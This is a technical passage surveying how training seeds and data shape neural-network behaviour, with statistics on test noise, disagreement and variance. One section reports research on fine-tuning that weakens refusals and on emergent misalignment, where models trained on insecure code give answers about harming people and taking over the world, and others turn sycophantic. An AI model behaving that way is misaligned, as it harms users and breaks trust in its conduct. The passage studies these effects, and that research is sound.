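Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one intermediate layer, trained from random weights on a simplified dataset, almost always comes to rely on the simple feature. The probability of any other result shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. Combining several independently trained models didn't help much, since all of them ignored the complex features.

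The contrast in these datasets is sharper than it usually is in ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because its features are easier to define. The agreement also depends on the training method. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that gets networks to use the photograph half of the digit-and-photograph task, so the data allowed other solutions that standard training consistently did not find.

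### The same noise, the same picture

Diffusion models provide the best support for Betker's observation that different models trained on one dataset produce the same images. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) compared models trained on the same dataset. Each model started from the same random noise and generated images without adding further randomness. The images were nearly identical, whatever the models' architecture or training procedure.

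A likely reason is that the training task leaves little undecided. Suppose the data consists of single numbers, half of them +1 and half −1, and training adds random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a model must estimate the original number from the noisy value y with the smallest average squared error, the best answer is

E[x | y] = tanh(y)

For y = 0.5 this is about 0.46. Any value of y can occur in training, so the data determines the best answer everywhere. The spam filter was different, because an email with only one of the two features never appeared in its training set.

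The example doesn't fully explain real diffusion models. With a finite training set, a model that gave the exact best answer at every step would only reproduce its training pictures. But *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* reports that models also agree in a "generalization regime", where they produce new pictures. That agreement probably depends on the models' shared inductive biases as well as on the data.

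### Why some runs agree and others split

Together, these studies suggest an explanation, although none tested it directly. Runs should agree when training determines the right answer on the inputs used to compare them, as it largely does for diffusion models. When it doesn't, agreement should depend on how strongly the architecture and training method favour one of the possible rules. A digit is so much easier to learn than a photograph that every run relies on the digit. In CoinRun, moving right is probably much easier to learn than recognising a coin.

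The maze agents faced a much more even choice. A pure yellow line on a black background looks identical in the red and green grids, and the usual random initial weights favour neither, so the seed can break the tie. The posterior view also predicts a split when two rules have nearly equal prior probability.

The same-different models are harder to explain this way, because the team didn't identify the rule that the poor runs had learned. One maze result also fits the explanation badly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red grid, so the agents had no choice of grid, and the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

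## Fine-tuning the same language model twice

Pretraining a large language model is so expensive that most people who adapt one start from weights someone else has trained. Two developers can fine-tune the same model on the same examples and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The hundred BERTs were fine-tuned this way, and they varied in how they handled grammar. Chat models can also vary in conduct, such as how often they comply with dangerous requests.

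### What the seed changes in a chat model

BERT needed a new output layer with random starting weights. A chat model keeps its old output layer, so if a developer retrains all its weights, the seed mainly sets the order of the examples. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. A pretrained weight matrix W₀ becomes

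W = W₀ + s · B · A

where s is a fixed scale and only A and B change during training. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the inner dimension of B · A is 32, the two new matrices hold about 262,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product is then zero, so every copy initially behaves exactly like the original model. The first update changes only B, but the change depends on A, so runs with different seeds differ after the first step even if they train on the same batch.

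In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) repeated a LoRA run with a new seed, which changed the starting values of the matrix A and the order of the examples. The pretrained weights, training corpus, settings, number of steps and test questions stayed the same.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured how much the damage depends on the seed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without any safety-related questions. For each pairing of model and dataset, they trained five copies that differed only in seed. After each epoch,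 they gave every copy 440 unsafe instructions and used an automatic judge to calculate its harmfulness score, the share of instructions it fulfilled.

Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every pairing, but by different amounts. Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, for example, scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 instructions. The seed is probably not responsible for all of that gap, because it is the widest of many the team measured and seems to come from tests in which the models chose their words partly at random.

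The content of the data had a clearer effect. The team had Llama answer the same questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness scores were much lower than after training on the original answers, so most of the damage came from the content of those answers and not from fine-tuning itself. The data seems to determine the direction and rough size of the change, while individual copies vary around the average.

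This variation can mislead anyone who trains only one copy. For example, choosing words more randomly raised Llama's average harmfulness score, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone relying on a single run could have concluded the opposite.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave answers about harming people and taking over the world, although its training examples contained nothing like this.

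Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* and found the same effect. On the original eight test questions, 7.5% of the answers counted as misaligned, compared with 0.2% for a copy trained on secure code.

The examples don't determine how the model behaves in other situations, much as the training emails didn't for the spam filter. None of the examples is an ordinary conversation, so they are consistent with a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well, and also with one that behaves badly everywhere.

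To test how reliably the effect occurs, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and planned to do this with two seeds per model. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

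The alignment delta is the average score of the secure-code copy minus that of the insecure-code copy. Only two of the 12 models showed consistent emergent misalignment, defined as a positive and statistically significant delta (p < 0.05) with both seeds.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Delta, seed 100 | Delta, seed 200 | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
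| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |

Six other models showed no effect with either seed. The last model showed none with the first seed and has no result for the second.

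The figures are weak evidence that the seed decided whether the last three models in the table became misaligned. All three have positive deltas with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance with a delta of 0.99, while Qwen3-235B reached it with 1.02. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.9, so test noise alone could easily produce the gap of 0.95 between its seeds. Each delta also depends on two trained copies, and some of the variation may come from the copy trained on secure code.

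Two seeds per model are enough to show that emergent misalignment occurs much less reliably than the GPT-4o result suggested, but too few to estimate how often a particular model would develop it.

The seed may also affect when bad behaviour appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, that copy came from step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

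The two seeds differed more on a test of truthfulness. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before its truthfulness fell significantly. With the other, truthfulness fell before the model had made any measurable progress on the task. The exact training step at which each drop occurred is uncertain because it depends on a separate significance test at each saved copy of the model.

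Changing the data made a larger difference than changing the seed. When the pair fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, compared with 7 of the 23 combinations of model and seed fine-tuned on insecure code. This is probably partly because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about safety and harm.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rates also depend on the test questions, the judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. Differences between seeds within one study are therefore easier to interpret than differences between studies.

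### How predictable the misalignment is

Other work from 2026 finds more regularity. If the insecure-code examples allow both a narrow solution and a broad one, a different way of training might reach the narrow one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative solutions by repeatedly fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training.

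They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. A large lead in alignment score would suggest that the first run had found a solution that fits the advice just as well but generalizes less beyond it. On sets of 24 questions, the largest leads ranged from about 10 to 19 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or more, they shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent differences came from having too few questions.

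The search found no strong example of an alternative solution. Zhang and colleagues say the runs may all have reached the same minimum of the loss, or different minima that all produce misalignment. They also cite earlier work in which the broad solution was easier to reach than the narrow one. Such an inductive bias would explain why their runs had similar results even though the data allowed another solution. Training on insecure code left most of the open models in the seed comparison unaffected, so this explanation would fit the financial advice data better than the insecure code.

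The search compared individual runs but didn't predict any run's outcome from the data alone. A run's training loss predicted its alignment score fairly well, but a developer knows that loss only after training. The experiment also covered only one model and one dataset, and it varied the schedule instead of the seed.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predict which prompts will bring out the worst answers. For each prompt they record the base model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes the text. They then measure how far these lie from the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts:

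distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the list of activations for the test prompt, c is the average of these lists over the training prompts, and cos measures how closely a and c point in the same direction. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation over 12 combinations of model and dataset was −0.73. The team calculated it on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using each model's best-performing layer, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

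This method can't predict differences between seeds because it uses only the base model and the training data, which are the same for every run. At best it describes the average run. It also predicts how the prompts rank by misbehaviour, not the overall level, and two copies could share a ranking while one misbehaves far more often. The team fine-tuned one model per combination, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking varies between seeds.

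Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closer to predicting a single run. They fine-tuned five models under many different settings to give unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers in one domain, such as medicine. They then compared how often each finished model did so in that domain, p_in, with how often it did so in another, such as cooking, p_out. The two rates roughly followed a straight line after a transformation:

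Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With the made-up values a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of cooking questions. If it gave them to 84% of medical questions, it would give them to about 54% of cooking questions.

The line was similar across models. When the team fitted it to some models and used it to predict the rates of another, it explained a median of 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. Each prediction for an individual fine-tuned model requires measuring that finished model's behaviour in the training domain, so a developer couldn't use the line to predict in advance which seed would produce the worse copy. But if two seeds produced different rates of bad medical advice, the developer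 could use it to estimate how far the copies would differ on cooking.

The line also depends on the training method. Updating only the last three layers generally made it less steep for unsafe answers, so models that had learned the bad medical advice well carried it over less to other subjects. Because the data was the same, this difference is hard to reconcile with Betker's claim that only the dataset matters.

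### Reward models that agree only on the test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second network, the reward model, to score a chat model's answers. Developers fine-tune the reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, it treats the probability that people prefer y₂ as

P(y₂ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

where r is the score and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so the preferences leave the overall level of the scores open for every prompt.

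In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used a small penalty to make the scores of different reward models comparable, then studied the disagreement that remained. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion weights. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the sample of text, so the pretraining runs did not use exactly the same data.

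The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out preferences. In judging summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models agreed much less on new answers. When each reward model picked the best of 16 generated answers to a prompt, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Some of those choices may have been between answers with nearly equal scores, so how the models scored one another's picks is a better measure of real disagreement.

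Every reward model makes errors, so choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest favours answers it overrates. As expected, other reward models gave the chosen answers lower scores. Reward models that shared a pretraining run with the model that chose the answers scored them higher than those that didn't, which suggests that models from the same run had inherited some of the same errors.

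Reinforcement learning made the problem worse. For the Reddit task, the team trained another T5 model to write summaries that one reward model scored highly. As training went on, the reward models' scores for its summaries increasingly diverged, particularly between reward models from different pretraining runs. The summary writer became tuned to the reward model that trained it, so a reward model's seed can affect a second model that never used that seed. Combining several reward models helped but did not remove the errors they shared. These T5 models are old and small, but the result is a good reason to expect that comparing copies fine-tuned from one base model would understate how much refusals vary across pretraining runs.

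### Three runs of a Greek reasoning model

Kirouane and Petrocheilos built new training corpora to improve their models' scores on Greek reasoning questions. They then retrained one configuration of a Qwen model with 36 billion weights, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
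| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that had been measured, and it invalidated five conclusions that had already been written down. One recipe effect, of 6.9 points, survived because it held across 15 separately trained models.

The pair describe the training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from testing on 1,000 questions. They seem to be comparing the 7.7-point range with that margin. The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. If ±3.4 is an ordinary 95% margin, the standard deviation from sampling is about 1.7 points. Variance in the strict sense is the square of the standard deviation, so the training variance would be more than six times the sampling variance.

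However, three runs give only a rough estimate of the training standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two good runs and one bad one may also reflect an occasional failure rather than an even spread. Assuming the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, the pair calculate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a 3.2-point difference about 40, both more than they could afford.

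The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and much of the variation in results came from how readily the models answered "unknown". In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3% because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown statements barely changed.

Other behaviours were steady across the three copies. All three reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The steady length is better evidence of consistency than the shared language, which is partly a ceiling effect because a model can't use more than 100% Greek. A likely reason for both is that the training data repeatedly showed Greek reasoning in much the same style, which left little room for the seed to affect either.

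## Telling a real difference between runs from test noise

The 7.7-point gap between copies of the Greek reasoning model was too large to ignore, but much smaller gaps can also mislead. In 2021, David Picard found seeds whose test accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by 1.3 points, while the two best methods on that benchmark have usually been less than one point apart. Gaps this small may not show which model is better, because two models that are equally good overall can score differently on the 10,000 pictures that happen to be in the test set.

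### Lucky seeds on a second test

Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* examines how much of the variation between seeds is of this kind. Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, average test accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points, and some runs reached 95%, making about a tenth fewer errors than the average run.

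If those seeds had produced better models, those models should also have scored higher on new pictures. Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 and compared each run's scores on them. The best run on one half was not above average on the other half. The runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so a developer who picked the best of many seeds would have gained almost nothing.

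By contrast, among runs that stopped after 4 epochs, those that did well on one half of the test tended to do well on the other, so the runs really did differ in quality. This fits Betker's condition that models need enough training time, although the result covers only average accuracy on familiar data.

Seeds can also differ in other properties, in ways that carry over to new test data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied how often a mathematical proof can guarantee that small changes to an input won't alter a model's answer. Over ten seeds, this measure had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. The correlation between seeds' scores on separate sets of test data was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, compared with 3.1% for accuracy in Jordan's experiment. Some seeds therefore seem to be better in this respect, but it is unclear how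 dependable the advantage is, because there were only ten runs and the two correlations were very different.

### What independent errors would produce

Let p be the share of runs that get a particular input right. If two runs are chosen at random, the probability that one is right and the other wrong is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when every run gives the same result and reaches its maximum of 50% when half of them are right. In a test with two possible answers, it equals the disagreement between runs. With more answers, two runs can give different wrong answers, so the measured disagreement may be higher.

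Across seeds, the result on one input behaves like the flip of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p). If the flips for different inputs are independent, the variance of accuracy over n inputs is

Var(accuracy) = (mean of p(1 − p)) / n

The standard deviation is then at most √(disagreement / 2n).

Independence means that a run that recognises one picture is no more or less likely to recognise another. For example, 36.2% of Jordan's fully trained networks recognised one test picture and 60.7% recognised another. If errors were independent, 21.97% would be expected to recognise both, and 21.83% did. Of nearly 50 million pairs of test pictures, only five differed from the rate expected under independence by more than 2 percentage points.

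That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because tiny dependencies add up. If every pair had a covariance of just 0.01, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be about 10 points. The total variance is a better check because it includes all the pairs. For the 64-epoch runs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. For the 4-epoch runs, independent errors would give 0.22, and Jordan observed 0.56.

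The excess makes it possible to estimate how much true accuracy varies, where true accuracy means accuracy over the whole distribution behind the test set:

Var(true accuracy) ≈ n/(n − 1) · [observed variance − (mean of p(1 − p)) / n]

Jordan proves that this estimate is correct on average. It gives a standard deviation of 0.52 points after 4 epochs and 0.033 after 64. About 95% of the variance in the fully trained networks' test scores was therefore noise.

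The networks still differed from one another. A fully trained network gives the same answer to a picture every time, so the picture that 36.2% of networks recognised separates some seeds from others quite reliably. Only the overall score is a noisy measure, because each network's extra successes and failures nearly cancel out over many pictures. The results support the claim that data determines a model's average score, but not the claim that it determines what each run will do.

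### The two spreads among the BERTs

The same formulas can be applied to the 100 copies of BERT. Two copies disagreed on 6.9% of the 9,815 ordinary MNLI pairs on average, which gives a standard deviation of at most

√(0.069 / (2 × 9,815)) ≈ 0.0019, or 0.19 points

The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution are typically about five standard deviations apart. If p is a model's probability of answering correctly, p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which gives an upper limit on the test noise for the 1,000 HANS pairs that swap subject and object.

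| | Ordinary MNLI pairs | Subject and object swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test pairs | 9,815 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation from independent errors (points) | at most 0.19 | at most 1.6 |
| Expected range over 100 runs (points) | at most 0.9 | at most 8 |
| Observed range (points) | 1.2 | 66 |

The range on ordinary pairs is a little wider than independent errors would usually produce. A true standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs would account for the excess. The two clusters that Juneja and colleagues found are a likely source, because a half-point gap between 12 runs and the other 88 would alone produce a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Within the larger cluster, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points, close to what independent errors would produce.

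Independent errors can explain less than 1% of the variance on the swapped pairs, so the copies must differ in something that affects many of these sentences together, such as how heavily they rely on word overlap.

A more familiar formula for test error, √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is accuracy, gives 0.37 points on the ordinary pairs, about twice as much. It describes how one model's score would vary across new test sets. It overstates the noise between runs scored on the same test, because many questions are easy or hard for all of them. McCoy and colleagues found that all 100 copies were right, or all were wrong, on 72% of the pairs, which therefore add nothing to the variance between copies. Only 8 pairs split the copies exactly in half.

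To compare two runs, let d be the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the runs are equally good overall, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly √(d/n). For two BERTs on the ordinary pairs, this is at most 0.27 points, so a gap of less than about half a point is weak evidence that one is better. Comparing the best and worst of 100 copies requires a stricter standard, because they were chosen for their extreme scores.

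The 7.7-point gap between the Greek models easily passes this test, because the standard error over 1,000 questions is at most about 2.3 points.

Whether seeds differ by more than test noise also depends on the benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) tested pairs of language models that differed only in training seed. One question-answering benchmark gave more statistically significant gaps than chance would produce, while HellaSwag, where models choose a sensible ending to a passage, gave fewer.

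### Why well-calibrated runs must disagree

Jordan also explains why test scores vary even when true accuracy hardly does. The explanation rests on calibration across runs. In a task with two labels, cat and dog, this means that if 70% of runs label each picture in some group "cat", then 70% of the pictures in that group should be cats.

1. Take all the pictures that a share q of runs label "cat". With perfect calibration, a share q of these pictures are cats.
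2. On the cats, a share 1 − q of runs are wrong, and on the dogs a share q are wrong. The average error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on each picture with probability 2q(1 − q), so disagreement equals error.
4. The variance of the result on each picture is q(1 − q), whichever label is correct. This is half the error.
5. Averaging over all values of q and allowing for real differences between runs gives the expected variance on a test of n pictures:

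Var(test accuracy) = error / (2n) + (1 − 1/n) · Var(true accuracy)

If runs don't really differ in quality, the formula gives a standard deviation between runs of about 0.14 percentage points for an error of 4% on 10,000 test pictures. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-label tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways. Its predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in the observed standard deviations. For more than two labels, the proof gives only a lower limit on the variance.

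Test noise is therefore unavoidable for calibrated runs that make any errors. If the runs always agreed, they would be unanimous even when wrong, which calibration rules out. But calibration doesn't explain why true accuracy varies so little, because the last term in the formula could be large. Jordan's evidence that the term is small comes from measurement, not the proof.

### When disagreement estimates the error

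A developer can measure how often two copies of a model disagree without having labelled data. If that rate equals the error rate, training a model twice and comparing the copies' predictions is enough to estimate how often they are wrong. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this often works surprisingly well for image classifiers. The table gives averages over 100 networks per row, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

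| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training pictures | 34.1% | 35.4% |

The estimate is slightly too low when the runs share their training pictures, but it still tracked small changes in error when the team varied settings such as the network's width and depth. The proof covers only the average over many pairs of runs, so it doesn't explain why a single pair was usually enough.

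The estimate fails when the runs are no longer calibrated. Suppose 70% of runs call each of 1,000 pictures a cat, but only 400 of the pictures are cats. The disagreement is still 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, but the error is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54%, and this loss of calibration can't be detected from the runs' answers alone.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular because checking the calibration on new data requires the labels the method is supposed to replace. They also found that calibration worsens as disagreement rises, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable where a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels, but had some success on unfamiliar data. They trained classifiers on one of four styles of picture and tested them on the others. For pretrained networks,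 disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

The estimate can fail badly, as it did for the BERTs. On ordinary MNLI pairs, their disagreement was 6.9%, less than half their error of about 16%. McCoy and colleagues point out that some of the pairs every copy got wrong arguably have incorrect labels, but the error would still be about 11% if all the pairs that every copy got wrong were left out. On the HANS passive pairs, every copy was almost always wrong. The error was about 99%, so the disagreement can't have been much above 2%.

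### Where true accuracy varies

Jordan's finding that all seeds are about equally good applies to stable training and familiar data. To test other conditions, Jordan trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer network on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five kinds of test data.

| Test data | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
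| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three sets differ from the training data by design, and on each of them the variance was at least six times as large as on ImageNet-V2. Among 50 runs, there will typically be a pair whose true accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch differs by more than a percentage point. Runs' accuracies on one of these sets generally didn't correlate with their accuracies on another, except for a modest correlation between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many sketch-like images.

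These differences are real, but much smaller than the 17-point standard deviation on BERT's swapped pairs. Unfamiliar data alone may not produce a large spread. When every sentence in a test depends on the same rule, a difference in how runs handle that rule shows up in their scores, while a broad collection of pictures probably averages over many small differences that partly cancel.

True accuracy can also vary on familiar data if training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned the base and large versions of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one. Trying several seeds and keeping the best is therefore sensible for the large version but makes very little difference for the base version.

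### Choosing a measure

The standard deviation of accuracy is easy to calculate, but it mixes real differences between runs with noise that depends on the size of the test. With 6.9% disagreement and independent errors, the standard deviation would be about 0.19 points on 9,815 questions and 0.02 on a million. It can also change little when the real differences change a lot. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose about fivefold.

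Disagreement on individual examples doesn't shrink as the test grows, and it shows differences between models with equal scores. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give the extreme case of two models that are each right on a different half of the questions. Both score 50%, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero, yet on every question one model is right and the other is wrong.

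The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Du and Nguyen compared five ways of fine-tuning BERT on the paraphrase task, with ten seeds each. Mixout was the most stable method by standard deviation but the second least stable by disagreement. Disagreement is probably the better guide here, because the test had only about 200 questions and independent errors alone could produce most of the standard deviation. Neither measure shows whether the runs follow different rules. To find that out, a researcher needs to check whether their errors are concentrated on one kind of input.

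KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models assign, not just their final answers:

KL(P, Q) = sum over x of P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer x. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one model gives the first a probability of 60% while the other gives it 90%. They choose the same answer, but the divergence is about 0.45 bits. If they instead give the first answer 51% and 49%, they choose different answers, but the divergence is only about 0.001 bits. KL divergence is a good measure of differences in confidence, but it can be close to zero even when the models choose different answers.

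Language models can also be compared without test questions, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much their probabilities for text differ. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 texts. Fully trained versions of a 410-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text when only the seed changed. Pythia models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. The team left out two of the nine seeds because their training loss had spiked, so the 0.1 figure excludes the runs most likely to be unusual. An average over general text could also miss a large difference on rare requests.

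A correlation across seeds can show whether two behaviours vary together, but noise in either score weakens it. If a and b are the shares of variance in the two scores that reflect real differences, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other, the corrected correlation is

r(true) = r(observed) / √(a · b)

A researcher can estimate these shares by testing the same models again. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) did this with agents trained in small grid worlds. Repeated test scores of the same trained networks correlated at 0.81 for agents with memory and 0.70 for agents without it. Test noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for agents with memory and 37% for those without. For some other measures in the study, it accounted for about three-quarters.

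The correction matters most for ordinary accuracy. In Jordan's ImageNet runs, real differences made up about 8% of the variance in test scores. The correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was below 0.1, and correcting for noise in the ImageNet scores would raise it to at most about 0.35. The correction increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the correlation, so the corrected correlation may be of little use with a few dozen runs.

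## How much variation belongs to the data and how much to the run

Once test noise is ruled out, differences between models can come from training on different data or from separate runs on the same data. Comparing these two sources takes several datasets and several runs on each. Few studies have both, because every extra run takes as much compute as the first.

### Splitting the variance

Let D be a data recipe, a training corpus as defined by its sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing. Let Y be a measurement on one model trained on D, such as the share of requests it refuses, and let m(D) be the average of Y over many runs on that recipe. The law of total variance states that

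Var(Y) = Var(m(D)) + E[Var(Y | D)]

The term Var(m(D)) is the variance between the recipes' averages. The term E[Var(Y | D)] is the variance between runs on one recipe, averaged over the recipes. Dividing the variance between recipes by the total gives the data's share:

data share = Var(m(D)) / Var(Y)

This share is also a ceiling on prediction. If a rule p(D) predicts Y from the composition of the data alone, averaging Ilyas and Engstrom's split of the prediction error over the recipes gives

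E[(Y − p(D))²] = E[Var(Y | D)] + E[(m(D) − p(D))²]

Even a perfect rule removes only the last term, so a predictor that uses only the data's composition can explain at most the share of variation that comes from the data.

Nobody knows m(D) exactly, so a developer might instead predict a run from another run on the same recipe, but this is less accurate. Across recipes, the correlation between two such runs equals the data share, so the best linear prediction of one from the other explains a fraction of the variance equal to the data share squared. With a data share of 73%, a single earlier run explains about 53% of the variance.

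In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on eight versions of the same 18 million web pages, one raw and seven cleaned by different methods. They scored the models on 22 tasks, using a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. The models with 400 million weights scored between 0.126 and 0.153.

Suppose five runs on one corpus average 0.1539 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, and five runs on another average 0.1416 with a standard deviation of 0.0036.

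- The averages are 0.0123 apart, so each lies 0.00615 from their midpoint. The variance between recipes is 0.00615², or 0.0000378.
- The variance between runs is the average of 0.0039² and 0.0036², or 0.0000141.
- The data share is 0.0000378 / 0.0000519, or about 73%.

The training corpus explains 73% of the variance, leaving 27% unexplained. The 73% is slightly too high, because each corpus's average over five runs still contains some run-to-run noise, which tends to push the two averages apart. Subtracting that noise lowers the share to 72%.

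The share of variation that comes from the data depends on which corpora are compared. The main comparison in Yu and colleagues gives one score per corpus. If the standard deviation between runs is about 0.004, as in the example, the data account for roughly 80% of the variation across all eight corpora. For the three corpora that scored 0.1465, 0.1461 and 0.1429, the estimate is zero, because their scores differ by less than separate runs on a single corpus typically would.

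### 150 models from 25 recipes

DataDecide, a collection of language models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, includes three runs of each of 25 pretraining recipes at one billion weights, which makes it possible to separate variation due to the data from variation due to the run. Each run trained on 100 billion tokens, and its seed set both the initial weights and the order of the data. Magnusson and colleagues use the collection to test how well small experiments rank recipes. They measure this by decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs that an experiment puts in the same order as the one-billion-weight models' average scores over three seeds.

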